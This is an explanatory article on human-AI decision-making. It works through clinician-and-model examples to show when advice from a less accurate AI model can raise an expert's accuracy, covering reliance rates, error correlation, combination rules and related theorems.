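# Can an expert do better with advice from an AI model less accurate than the expert?

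## What does it mean for an expert with a weaker model to beat the expert alone?

A clinician reads 100 scans and gets 80 right, while an AI model gets 73 of the same scans right. If the clinician could see the model's answer on each scan before settling on a reading, could the clinician get more than 80 right?

The question belongs to a field with several names, including human-AI collaboration and AI-assisted decision-making, that has grown quickly as people have begun using models in medicine, law and finance. In much of this work a person makes the final decision, because the law requires it or because a mistake would do too much harm. The model is sometimes more accurate than that person and sometimes less. A less accurate model may still be a useful adviser, just as doctors ask for second opinions from colleagues no better than themselves because a colleague may notice something they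 missed.

The clinician's accuracy without the model, 80%, is the *expert-alone* accuracy. The model's accuracy with no human involved, 73%, is the *model-alone* accuracy. The *accuracy gap* is the difference between them, here 7 percentage points. *Team accuracy* is the accuracy of the final decisions, which combine the expert's and the model's judgements. Comparing these figures is fair only if they all come from the same kind of cases.

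### Augmentation and synergy

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, distinguishes two senses in which people can do better with a model. *Augmentation* means that the team is more accurate than the human alone. *Synergy*, which other researchers call complementarity, means that the team is more accurate than both the human alone and the model alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses *impairment* for cases in which the model's help makes human decisions worse.

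For the clinician, augmentation and synergy are the same, because any team that gets more than the clinician's 80 right also gets more than the model's 73. In general, synergy requires the team to outperform whichever of the expert and the model is more accurate alone. When that is the expert, the team only has to outperform the expert.

When the model is more accurate than the person, its advice can improve the person's accuracy without raising it above the model's. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which crowdworkers (laypeople paid to do small online tasks) tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were 55% accurate on their own, the model was 73% accurate, and those who saw the model's predictions were 69% accurate. This is a large augmentation, but people with the model's help were still four points less accurate than the model alone.

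Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people working with a model did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse by 0.35 than whichever of the two was better alone. Only 171 of the comparisons came from experiments that also measured the model by itself. For the rest, we can't tell whether the model was better or worse than the people it advised, so the average gain over people alone is weak evidence about the clinician.

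### Four ways to join two judgements

The clinician may read the scan and commit to an answer before seeing the model's. Radiologists call a model in this role a second reader, according to the European Society of Thoracic Imaging's guide, *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*; *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls the arrangement human-first. It gives researchers a record of what the expert thought before seeing the advice, so they can count *corrected errors*, where the expert was first wrong, the model was right and the final decision was right, and *induced errors*, where the expert was first right, the model was wrong and the final decision was wrong. The clinician scores above 80 if the corrected errors outnumber the induced ones, provided that nothing else changes between the first answer and the last.

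Or the model's answer is on the screen from the start, in which case radiologists speak of a concurrent reader. Here no first answer exists, and researchers have to estimate expert-alone accuracy from other people or another session. The order also changes what experts do. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the model's output at once and some only after a provisional diagnosis. Those who had already committed themselves agreed with the model less, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their answers. (The model in that study was more accurate than the radiologists, so their stubbornness had a price that it might not have with a weaker one.)

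In a third arrangement, the clinician and the model answer separately, and a *fixed combination rule*, a formula or procedure set in advance, combines their answers into one. The clinician doesn't choose the final answer. The rule might average the two probabilities of disease and report disease if the average is above 50%, or it might flag a scan whenever either the clinician or the model flags it.

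Finally, the expert and the model can split the work. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a study of content moderation, people chose in advance the kinds of input on which they could trust the model. A model that is less accurate overall may still be more accurate than the clinician on some recognisable type of scan, and the clinician could hand over those scans and keep the others.

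Most of the evidence is about advice, where a human makes the final decision after getting input from a model. More than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024 worked this way. Only three experiments assigned separate sub-tasks to the human and the model beforehand.

### The ceiling

The highest accuracy possible from choosing between the expert's answer and the model's is the share of cases in which at least one of them is right.

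*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the possible gain from combining a human and a model with 25 imaginary decisions. The model alone gets 12 right and the human alone gets 10, but both are wrong on only 5. Someone who picked the correct answer whenever either of them had it would therefore get 20 right.

The clinician's ceiling depends in the same way on how many scans both the clinician and the model misread, so the accuracy gap alone does not determine it. If the model also misreads all 20 of the scans the clinician misreads, the ceiling is 80 and the clinician gains nothing by picking between the two answers. If the model reads 12 of those 20 correctly, the ceiling is 92. If it reads all 20 correctly, which is possible with accuracies of 80 and 73, the ceiling is 100.

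A high ceiling doesn't guarantee high team accuracy either, because a real clinician has to guess which answer is right and will sometimes guess wrong. In Hemmer and colleagues' example, the team makes 9 errors, 4 fewer than the model alone. The team correctly makes 3 decisions that only the human had right and 3 that neither had right, but gets 2 wrong that the model had right on its own.

Those 3 decisions that neither party had right show that a team can in principle pass the ceiling. To do so, it must do more than choose between two finished answers. In an example from the same paper, a radiologist suspects malignant cancer and the model's answer is no cancer. The radiologist looks at the regions of the image that led to the model's answer, considers them with the patient's history, and correctly concludes that the tumour is benign. This is harder on a yes-or-no question, because if both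 parties are wrong, they have given the same answer. The clinician would have to overturn a reading on which both agreed, and a bare answer from the model gives no reason to do that.

### Where the difference comes from

Everything so far depends on the expert and the model making mistakes on different cases. Hemmer and colleagues give two sources of such differences. One is *information asymmetry*, in which the two have different evidence. A radiologist can talk to the patient and read the medical record, while a model may have only the pixels of the scan. The model can also have more evidence than the person, as when a driving assistance system has laser sensors that the driver lacks. The other source is *capability asymmetry*, in which the two have the same evidence but process it differently. A model may detect tiny variations in an image that no person would see, while people have a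 general understanding of the world and can learn a task from a few examples.

They tested each source in an online experiment. The participants were not experts, and the models were somewhat more accurate than the participants, so neither experiment matches the clinician's case. Both experiments used the human-first order.

In one study, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses with help from a model that knew the address, the floor area and the number of rooms. About half the participants also saw a photograph of each house, which the model never had. Without the model's advice, the average error was about $251,000 for participants who saw no photographs and $201,000 for those who did. With the advice, these errors fell to about $160,000 and $148,000. The model's own average error was $163,000, and only the advised participants with photographs beat it by a statistically significant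 margin.

The test of capability bears more directly on the accuracy gap. In it, 144 people identified the objects in 15 distorted images, with advice from one of two models. The researchers had trained one of the models to do well on images that people find hard. Each model got 4 of the 15 images wrong, an error rate of 27%, and people alone got about 30% wrong. People's error rate was 25% with advice from the ordinary model and 15% with advice from the specially trained one. The specially trained model therefore reduced people's errors about three times as much, even though the two models were equally accurate on these images.

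The contrast is partly a result of how the researchers chose the 15 images, which they picked so that the models would score the same but fail on different images. On the full test set, the specially trained model was less accurate, with 34% errors against 27%, so the training had led it to make more mistakes as well as different ones.

### Less accurate on which cases, and by what measure?

Whether a model is less accurate than an expert depends on the model, the expert, the cases they are tested on and how their answers are scored.

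*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested board-certified radiologists, trainees and general-purpose AI models on 50 difficult diagnostic cases. The radiologists got 83% right, the trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Within months, a paper from the same team, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, reported that a newer model had reached 57% on the same test. The gap between the best model and the radiologists fell from 53 points to 26, and a trainee could now get advice from a model more accurate than the trainee.

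The scoring matters as much. A second version of the test had 200 cases and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the most accurate model came close to the radiologists' accuracy. But on a score that subtracts points for confident mistakes, the radiologists earned 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points and the best model earned 758.

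Even where every answer is a plain yes or no, average accuracy hides something. *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased cases that a reader correctly flags, and *specificity* is the share of healthy cases that a reader correctly clears. Say that 20 of the 100 scans show disease. The clinician might find 10 of the 20 and clear 70 of the 80 healthy scans, for a total of 80. The model might find 18 of the 20 and clear only 55 of the healthy ones, for a total of 73. It is the less accurate reader and by far the better one at finding disease. (A rubber stamp marked "healthy" would also score 80.)

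Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) reports on 3,856 scans of blood vessels in the head, which radiologists read without seeing the output of an algorithm that checked the same scans for aneurysms. The algorithm's sensitivity (the share of aneurysms it found) was 84.6%, and the radiologists' was 71.8%. But when radiologists reported an aneurysm, they were right 92.7% of the time, against 78.2% for the algorithm. Calculating from these percentages gives about 66 mistakes for the radiologists (55 missed aneurysms and 11 false alarms) and about 76 for the algorithm (30 missed and 46 false alarms). So the algorithm was less accurate overall, by roughly a quarter of a percentage point, but it found 25 more aneurysms. The same calculation leaves no aneurysm that both missed, presumably because the researchers confirmed only those that one or the other had flagged. If so, both sensitivities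 are too high.

A model's balance between sensitivity and specificity also depends on the cut-off, which is the score a scan must reach to count as positive. Whoever installs the model sets it. A lower cut-off catches more disease but raises more false alarms. Hall (2026), in *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI*, describes how a model performed in two groups of men in screening programmes when researchers used a cut-off chosen for high specificity. In one group, the model found about 26% more high-grade cancers than radiologists did, but with more than twice as many unnecessary biopsies. In the other, it found about as many cancers as the radiologists, with over 19% fewer unnecessary biopsies. A hospital therefore has to test a model on its own patients to find out whether the model is weaker than its radiologists.

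### Is beating both the right goal?

Suppose the clinician does pass 80. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that researchers have made too much of this kind of success. Complementarity is relative, so a very inaccurate expert and a very inaccurate model can achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. Researchers can establish it only once they know the right answers, so it doesn't help a clinician who is still reading a scan. Overall accuracy can also rise while accuracy falls for some group of patients.

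Their alternative starts from reliabilism, the view in philosophy that a belief is justified if the process behind it usually gives true results. A patient needs to know whether the clinician and the model, working together under a given procedure, form a reliable process. A record of beating both the clinician alone and the model alone is good evidence of that, but they call it "evidential rather than constitutive" because it isn't what makes the process reliable. For example, no team can beat a perfect model, but a clinician who simply deferred to one would be reliable.

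Ferrario and colleagues hold that a model too unreliable to use alone can still be part of a reliable team if the procedure limits the model's influence. They imagine a mathematics student who uses an error-prone chatbot, checks its steps against textbooks, catches most of its mistakes and occasionally discovers one of his own.

They also want the gain weighed against the time the interaction takes. They multiply that time by a factor, which each institution sets according to how much improvement it demands for an hour of staff time, and subtract the result from the reduction in error. In their example, a forensic examiner compares voice recordings with the help of a speaker recognition tool. The examiner and the tool nearly always agree, the team is only slightly better than the stronger of them alone, and every extra round of comparison takes time that the examiner must document for a court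 with a backlog of cases.

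## How can advice from a less accurate model raise an expert's accuracy?

When the model and the clinician give the same answer, the clinician has little reason to change it, so nearly all the effect of advice comes from the scans on which they disagree. A weaker model is wrong more often than the clinician on those scans, but its advice can still raise the clinician's accuracy if the clinician switches to the model's answer mainly when the model is right.

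### Corrected errors against induced errors

Every case falls into one of four groups: the expert and the model are both right, both are wrong, only the expert is right, or only the model is right. Let *E* be the share of cases that only the expert gets right, and *M* the share that only the model gets right. The expert's accuracy without advice is the both-right share plus *E*, and the model's accuracy is the both-right share plus *M*, so the gap between them is *E* − *M*.

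Two rates describe how the expert handles disagreement. Let *a* be how often the expert switches to the model's answer when only the model is right, and *b* how often the expert switches when only the expert was right. Corrected errors then make up a share *aM* of all cases, and induced errors a share *bE*. If the expert never changes an answer that the model shares, no other case can change, and

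gain in accuracy = *aM* − *bE*.

The team is more accurate than the expert alone when *aM* is larger than *bE*. Dividing both sides by *bM*, and remembering that *E* equals *M* plus the gap, turns this into a condition on the two rates:

*a*/*b* > *E*/*M* = 1 + gap/*M*.

*E*/*M* is the break-even ratio. With a weaker model it is always above 1, so an expert who follows wrong advice as readily as right advice loses accuracy. An expert who is twice as likely to switch when the model is right gains only if *E* is less than twice *M*. (An expert who never falls for wrong advice has a *b* of zero, and for that expert every corrected error is pure gain.)

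Researchers have several names for these rates. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, call *a* "relative AI reliance" and 1 − *b* "relative self-reliance". They leave out cases where the person's first answer matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether the advice influenced the person in those cases.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same accounting to analyse ten datasets, calling *a* the hit rate and *b* the false alarm rate. The datasets contain over 41,000 decisions by doctors and laypeople, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people's own answer was wrong and the advice was right, they adopted the advice 34% of the time (*a* = 0.34). When their own answer was right and the advice was wrong, they switched to the advice 20% of the time (*b* = 0.20). The hit rate was therefore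 1.7 times the false alarm rate.

That ratio was more than high enough for those datasets, because the models were on average more accurate than the people. The model was right and the person wrong in about 21% of cases, and the reverse was true in about 13%, which puts the break-even ratio near 0.6. An expert advised by a less accurate model needs a higher ratio to break even.

### Two models with the same accuracy

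Suppose the clinician, who reads 80 of 100 scans correctly, can choose between two models that each read 73 correctly. One, the distinct model, makes many of its mistakes on scans the clinician finds easy. The clinician and this model are both right on 65 scans and both wrong on 12, while only the clinician is right on 15 and only the model is right on 8. The other, the similar model, tends to fail where the clinician fails. The clinician and this model are both right on 71 scans and both wrong on 18, while only the clinician is right on 9 and only the model is right on 2.

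Suppose the clinician switches to the model's answer in 75% of cases where only the model is right and 30% of cases where only the clinician was right. The ratio of these rates is 2.5. This is above the distinct model's break-even ratio of 15/8, or about 1.9, so the clinician should gain from its advice. On average, the clinician corrects 6 errors and introduces 4.5, and accuracy rises to 81.5%. The same ratio is below the similar model's break-even ratio of 9/2, or 4.5. With that model, the clinician corrects 1.5 errors and introduces 2.7 on average, and accuracy falls to 78.8%.

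The accuracy gap is 7 points in both cases, so it can't determine whether the clinician gains or loses accuracy. That depends on how the model does on the 20 scans the clinician misreads. The distinct model reads 8 of them correctly, and the similar model only 2. Hemmer and colleagues call the scans the model could correct (8 or 2) the *inherent* potential, and the scans both misread (12 or 18) the *collaborative* potential. Error correlation summarizes the same contrast and is 0 when the two parties' mistakes are unrelated. It is about 0.37 between the clinician and the distinct model, and about 0.71 between the clinician and the similar model.

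Rearranging the formula shows what the gap does contribute:

gain = (*a* − *b*)*M* − *b* × gap.

The first term is the gain from telling right advice from wrong, and it grows with the number of cases that the model gets right and the expert gets wrong. It is 3.6 points with the distinct model and 0.9 with the similar one. The second term is the loss from the model's lower accuracy, which is 0.30 × 7, or 2.1 points, with either model.

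These gains depend on the clinician telling good advice from bad fairly well. At the rates Berger and colleagues measured, 34% and 20%, the clinician's accuracy would fall to 79.7 even with the distinct model. A model 7 points less accurate than the clinician could still produce a small gain at those rates if its mistakes were entirely unrelated to the clinician's. Then *E* would be 21.6 and *M* would be 14.6, and accuracy would rise to 80.6.

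Real models may not make usefully different mistakes from people. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives how correlated a person's and a model's errors can be if the two are to do better together than either does alone, and finds that the conditions can be surprisingly strict. Current models did not naturally meet them on a range of real-world forecasting benchmarks, and prompts designed to make a model's errors run opposite to people's had little effect. So a hospital shouldn't assume that its second-best reader makes usefully different mistakes from its best.

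### An expert who can't tell good advice from bad

If the clinician is equally likely to switch whether the model is right or wrong, *a* equals *b*, the reward term disappears, and the gain is −*b* × gap. If both rates are 0.5, for example, the distinct model corrects 4 errors and induces 7.5, while the similar model corrects 1 and induces 4.5. Accuracy falls to 76.5 in both cases. For this clinician, the gap alone determines the result, so a model whose mistakes are very different from the clinician's is no better than an equally accurate model whose mistakes are similar.

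Schemmer and colleagues argue that if a model's errors are random and so can't be detected, a person who is more accurate on average should never follow its advice. An expert therefore has reason to listen to a weaker model only if its errors follow a pattern the expert can recognise, or if there is some other cue, such as how confident each party is.

Experts differ in their willingness to take advice as well as in discrimination, and greater willingness raises both *a* and *b*. Berger and colleagues separate willingness from discrimination using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how people pick out a signal from noise, with right advice as the signal. They note that taking more advice can lower accuracy when the human is more accurate than the model. When they compared advice with a procedure in which a second person settles disagreements, a more accurate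 human needed to be sceptical of advice in general and good at spotting the rare cases where the model was right.

A clinician advised by the similar model could do better by demanding stronger grounds before switching, even without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. In the standard version of the theory, the expert's impressions of right and wrong advice follow bell curves of equal width. On that assumption, the best policy would be to accept only about 26% of right advice and 3% of wrong advice, which would raise accuracy from 78.8% to 80.2%. Most of the damage in the original example therefore came from accepting advice too easily. But there are so few mistakes to correct that even the best policy is barely better than ignoring the model.

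*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes measuring separately what people lose by following a model too often or too seldom and what they lose by following it in the wrong cases. In data from an earlier experiment, the overall level of reliance was not the main source of loss. The paper notes that a remedy for one loss will probably affect the other.

Team accuracy alone can't show whether a gain came from accepting more good advice or from better telling good advice from bad. A clinician working with the distinct model also reaches 81.5 by accepting right advice 37.5% of the time and wrong advice 10% of the time, correcting 3 errors and adding 1.5. That clinician changes fewer than half as many answers as the one who corrects 6 errors and adds 4.5. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) objects to judging reliance by team accuracy for this reason.

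*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical case in which two kinds of explanation each raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. One does so by reducing the share of the AI's recommendations that people follow from 50% to 30%, and the other by increasing it to 90%. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would see no difference between the two explanations.

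### The condition as a theorem

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, extend this kind of accounting to general theorems for yes-or-no decisions. For each case, they record whether the human's first answer, the model's answer and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0). This gives eight *reliance patterns*. The table shows how many of the clinician's 100 scans fall into each pattern, given the switching rates of 75% and 30%.

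| Pattern | What happened | Distinct model | Similar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Both right; the clinician kept the answer | 65 | 71 |
| 110 | Both right; the clinician changed to a wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | The clinician kept a right answer against wrong advice | 10.5 | 6.3 |
| 100 | The clinician gave up a right answer (induced error) | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 011 | The clinician accepted right advice (corrected error) | 6 | 1.5 |
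| 010 | The clinician rejected right advice | 2 | 0.5 |
| 001 | Both wrong; the clinician changed to the right answer | 0 | 0 |
| 000 | Both wrong; the final decision was wrong too | 12 | 18 |

Two conditions apply to the patterns in which the human and the model disagree. *Human Correction* holds if the human is right more than half the time when the final decision sides with the human, so 101 is more common than 010. *Algorithmic Correction* holds if the model is right more than half the time when the final decision sides with the model, so 011 is more common than 100.

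A third condition, *Agreement*, requires the team to keep any answer that the human and the model share. Theorem 1 of the paper states that, given Agreement, the team achieves synergy if and only if both kinds of correction hold. This is because the team's decisions differ from the model's only where the team sided with the human, so the team beats the model exactly when siding with the human was right (101) more often than wrong (010). The team's decisions differ from the human's only where it sided with the model, so the team beats the human exactly when siding with the model was right (011) more often than wrong (100).

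By Proposition 3, Algorithmic Correction is necessary and sufficient for synergy when the human is more accurate than the model and Agreement holds. Human Correction then follows automatically, because augmentation and synergy coincide for such an expert. With the distinct model, pattern 011 occurs on 1.5 more scans than pattern 100, and pattern 101 occurs on 8.5 more than pattern 010. These margins differ by 7 scans, which is the accuracy gap between the expert and the model.

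Proposition 3 is the inequality from the start of this section in other notation. Pattern 011 is the share *aM* and pattern 100 is the share *bE*, so Algorithmic Correction holds exactly when *aM* is greater than *bE*. The result follows from counting and assumes nothing about how the expert thinks or how the model works. This makes it very general, but it also means the result can't predict whether a particular expert will gain.

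Advice raises the expert's accuracy when more than half of the expert's switches to the model's answer are right. With the distinct model, the clinician switches on 10.5 scans and is right to do so on 6 of them, or 57%. With the similar model, 1.5 of 4.2 switches are right, or 36%. The distinct model is right in only 8 of its 23 disagreements with the clinician, and the similar model in 2 of 11, so to get past half the clinician has to switch more often when the model is right than when it is wrong.

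Researchers often describe the aim of advice as "appropriate reliance", which Campagner and colleagues define as accepting right advice more often than rejecting it and rejecting wrong advice more often than accepting it. In the notation above, *a* is over one half and *b* is under one half. Appropriate reliance is neither sufficient nor necessary for advice to raise accuracy. The clinician who accepts 75% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice meets both conditions but still loses accuracy with the similar model. The more reserved clinician, who accepts 37.5% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice, fails the first condition but gains 1.5 points of accuracy with the distinct model.

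Theorem 3 lists extra conditions under which appropriate reliance does guarantee synergy. One condition, suited to an expert more accurate than the model, is that the expert rejects right advice more often than they make induced errors. Under appropriate reliance, corrected errors already outnumber rejections of right advice, so they must also outnumber induced errors. With the similar model, the clinician rejects right advice on 0.5 scans and makes 2.7 induced errors, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

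### Second thoughts about shared answers

Agreement is a simplification. Experts sometimes change an answer that the model has just confirmed, perhaps because they look at the scan again or notice something while checking the advice. The full formula therefore needs another term:

gain = *aM* − *bE* + (share of 001) − (share of 110).

Theorem 4 gives the exact condition for synergy without assuming Agreement. It uses the net harm in cases where the expert and the model are initially both right or both wrong, which is how often the expert spoils a shared right answer minus how often the expert repairs a shared mistake. For the advised expert to beat the expert alone, right advice must correct the expert more often than wrong advice misleads the expert, by a margin larger than the net harm. For the advised expert to beat the model, the expert must stay right despite wrong advice more often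 than the expert stays wrong despite right advice, also by a margin larger than the net harm. If the net harm is zero or negative, it is enough for both margins to be positive (Theorem 2). If the net harm is positive, larger margins can make up for it, as they did among the spinal X-rays in the paper's clinical data.

The clinician and the model are so often both right that changing even a small share of those answers matters. With the distinct model, both are right on 65 scans. If the clinician changes one in fifty of those answers to a wrong one, accuracy falls by 1.3 points, which removes most of the 1.5-point gain. To make up that loss, the clinician would have to correct about 11% of the 12 shared mistakes, on scans where the model's answer has just confirmed the clinician's wrong one.

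Campagner and colleagues observe that a designer can easily enforce Agreement by reopening a decision only when the two answers differ. This rule protects the 65 shared right answers but leaves no chance of correcting the 12 shared mistakes. The trade-off seems worthwhile for a clinician who sees only the model's yes or no, but may be less so if the model also supplies evidence that could lead the clinician to a new answer.

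### From the condition to the clinic

Algorithmic Correction describes how disagreements turn out, so a hospital can't install it. Campagner and colleagues acknowledge that working out which interventions would secure the underlying behaviour "is not trivial", and they leave it to future research. They also conclude that a team's success depends less on the accuracy of its members than on how it settles disagreements. The two models only partly support this. They are equally accurate but lead to different results, which fits the conclusion. However, even a clinician who settled every disagreement correctly would gain only 2 points from the similar model, against 8 from the distinct one.

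The switching rates *a* and *b* depend on the model as well as the expert. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people rely too much on highly capable systems and too little on less capable ones. A hospital that replaced its model would therefore change *M*, *E* and both switching rates at once, so it couldn't forecast the new team's accuracy by putting the old rates into the formula. Rates measured when experts answer first also may not hold when they see the model's answer from the start, because people are less willing to revise an answer they have committed to.

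The formula is also simplest when there are only two possible answers. With more, an expert can reject wrong advice and still choose another wrong answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes two hypothetical people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 classes with a model's help. The model's explanations let both of them tell perfectly when it is right. Both follow its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, yet their strategies give expected accuracies of 82% and 55%. Measures of reliance based on its outcome would give them almost equally good scores.

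A hospital that wants to measure its own gain in accuracy from old cases will need many of them, because the advice changes accuracy only when the clinician switches answers. In the example with the distinct model, the clinician switches on about one scan in ten, and 57% of those switches are right. A study would need about 380 switches, or about 3,600 scans, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that rate from an even split with the usual statistical test.

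## Are the two answers enough, or is more information needed to combine them?

A rule that uses only the clinician's yes or no and the model's yes or no has to choose between them only when they disagree, and it can base that choice only on who is right more often. If the mistakes of our 80% clinician and 73% model are unrelated, the clinician is right in about 22 of their 36 disagreements. The rule therefore gets the most scans right by always choosing the clinician's answer, which gives the same results as the clinician working alone.

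A clinician who follows right advice more often than wrong advice can do better than this, but only by using information beyond the two answers.

### Weighting votes by the odds of being right

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, found the best rule for any number of people voting on a yes-or-no question. They assumed that the designer of the rule knows each voter's accuracy, that the voters' mistakes are independent, and that the two answers are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. The best rule then gives each voter a weight and picks the answer with the greater total. For a voter who is right with probability *p*, the weight is

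*w* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)),

the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right.

The clinician's odds of being right are 80 to 20, or 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 gives a weight of 1.39. The model's odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7, which gives a weight of 0.99. Odds from independent sources multiply, so their logarithms add. If the clinician's answer is "disease" and the model's is "healthy", the odds of disease are 4 divided by 2.7, or about 1.5 to 1, so the clinician is still probably right. The model's answer has a positive weight but never changes the decision, and the same would be true of a model that was 79% accurate.

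Adding a third voter can make the weaker voters useful. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, in *Are Two Better than One?*, note that a majority vote among three people beats the best of them if the weights of any two add up to more than the weight of the third. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give an example in which three voters have accuracies of 55%, 60% and 70%, and the best voter should decide alone. If the weakest voter improves to 65%, a majority vote becomes the best rule and is right 71.9% of the time. By the same test, our clinician would gain from two independent models that were each 73% accurate, since a majority vote of the three would be right 84.8% of the time. But two models trained on similar scans would probably share many mistakes, so the second would add little.

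A hospital also has to estimate these accuracies from past cases. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, point out that no rule based on such estimates is best for every possible set of true accuracies. In small samples, the log-odds weights can be far off. For example, a model that got all five test scans right by luck would receive an infinite weight. With one clinician and one model, only the order of the weights matters, but even the estimated order can be wrong. On a test of 100 scans, our 73% model would outscore our 80% clinician about one time in ten.

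### When the two kinds of mistake differ

The deadlock also depends on treating "disease" and "healthy" alike. If the disease is rare, or one party makes mostly one kind of mistake, a scan that only the clinician flags is different from one that only the model flags, and a rule can handle them differently.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives an example in which 0.1% of patients have a disease. The clinician and the model each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't, and their mistakes are unrelated within each group. Out of 100,000 patients, 100 are sick. The clinician flags 70 of these and 999 healthy patients, so a patient the clinician flags has a 6.5% probability of disease. The same is true for the model. But the two flags coincide for 49 sick patients and about 10 healthy ones, so a patient with both flags has an 83.1% probability of disease.

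Treating every patient the clinician flags would produce 1,029 mistakes (999 false alarms and 30 missed cases), while treating nobody would produce 100. Treating only the patients whom both the clinician and the model flag would produce about 61. So it is worth acting on their combined answers, but not on either one's answers alone.

The clinician and the model in that example are equally accurate, but a less accurate model would also help. If the model found only 60% of cases and flagged 2% of healthy people, acting only when both the clinician and the model flagged someone would cut the mistakes from 100 to about 78.

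The disease needn't be rare, either. The clinician in the earlier example finds 10 of 20 diseased scans and clears 70 of 80 healthy ones, while the model finds 18 and clears 55. If their mistakes are again unrelated within each group, the clinician will flag about 8 scans that the model clears. Only 1 of these will show disease, because the model misses few diseased scans. A rule should therefore report disease only when both do. This rule gets 85.9 scans right, almost 6 more than the clinician, even though the model is 7 points less accurate than the clinician and the rule uses only their two answers.

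The gain comes entirely from a drop in false alarms, from 10 to about 3. Missed disease rises from 10 scans to 11, so a hospital that cares more about missed disease than about false alarms might not want this rule. The opposite rule, which reports disease when either the expert or the model does, would find 19 of the 20 diseased scans but clear only 48 of the 80 healthy ones.

### Calibrated probabilities and the no-free-lunch theorem

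Each party could give a probability of disease instead of a yes or no. A party's probabilities are *calibrated* if they match how often disease occurs. For example, 75% of the scans that the party rates at 75% show disease. Even if both parties' probabilities are calibrated, they are not necessarily safe to combine.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that the two answers are not enough. They consider fixed rules that turn the parties' calibrated probabilities into a yes or no. A rule is *reliable* if, in every possible situation, it is at least as accurate as the *least* accurate party. Even to meet this weak requirement, a rule must always follow the same party, except when another party gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. (If the party it follows gives exactly 50%, the rule must always make the same choice.) Averaging the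 probabilities is therefore not reliable, nor is deferring to whichever party is more confident.

A small example in the spirit of their proof shows how averaging fails. Take 14 scans:

| Scans | Truth | Clinician's probability of disease | Model's probability of disease | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Healthy | 40% | 75% | 57.5% |
| 9 | Disease | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
| 2 | Disease | 40% | 100% | 70% |

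Both the clinician and the model are calibrated. The clinician gives five scans a 40% chance of disease, and two of them show it. The model gives twelve scans a 75% chance, and nine of them show it. The clinician makes 2 mistakes, on the scans in the last row. The model makes 3, on the healthy scans, and so does the average of their two probabilities. If we add 14 more scans on which the clinician and the model swap roles, each makes 5 mistakes over all 28, and the average makes 6. Deferring to whichever is more confident also leads to 6 mistakes, because 75% is further from 50% than 40% is.

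A probability can be right across all the scans that receive it but wrong for the ones where the other party disagrees. The model's 75% is correct for its twelve scans as a group, but none of the three that the clinician rates at 40% shows disease. A hospital with records of both parties' probabilities on old scans could discover that scans with this combination are healthy, and a rule that used this fact would get all 28 scans right.

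Peng and colleagues conclude that a guarantee needs either independence between the parties' predictions or data on how those predictions relate to each other and to the true answers. Nobody can ensure that a human and a model are independent, so Peng and colleagues favour collecting the data. Shapley and Grofman give an extreme example of why individual accuracies aren't enough. On each question, one of three voters is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which, and the other two are usually right. If all three agree, their answer must be wrong, so the best rule is to do the opposite.

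The exception for certainty suggests a modest role for a weaker model, in which the expert makes the decisions and the model overrides only obvious errors. In theory, even 95% confidence isn't enough to justify overriding the expert, because the cases where the model's answer differs from the expert's may be the ones it gets wrong.

The theorem concerns the worst case. It shows that averaging will do badly in some conceivable situation, but gives no reason to think that such situations are common in radiology. It also applies only to yes-or-no decisions scored by the share correct. If the probabilities were scored by squared error instead, their average could never do worse than the worse of the two. A hospital therefore can't adopt a combination rule merely because both probabilities have passed a calibration test. It has to try the rule on cases that both the clinician and the model have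 read.

### How confidence breaks the deadlock

Suppose the model marks each answer "sure" or "unsure". It is right on 46 of the 50 scans where it is sure and 27 of the 50 where it is unsure, for the same total of 73. The clinician is right on 57 of the 60 scans where they are sure and 23 of the 40 where they are unsure, for a total of 80. If the model's confidence and mistakes are independent of the clinician's, a fixed rule can do the following.

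| What the rule knows besides the two answers | Best rule | Scans right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always follow the clinician | 80.0 |
| The model's confidence | Follow the model when it is sure | 86.0 |
| The clinician's confidence | Follow the model when the clinician is unsure | 86.2 |
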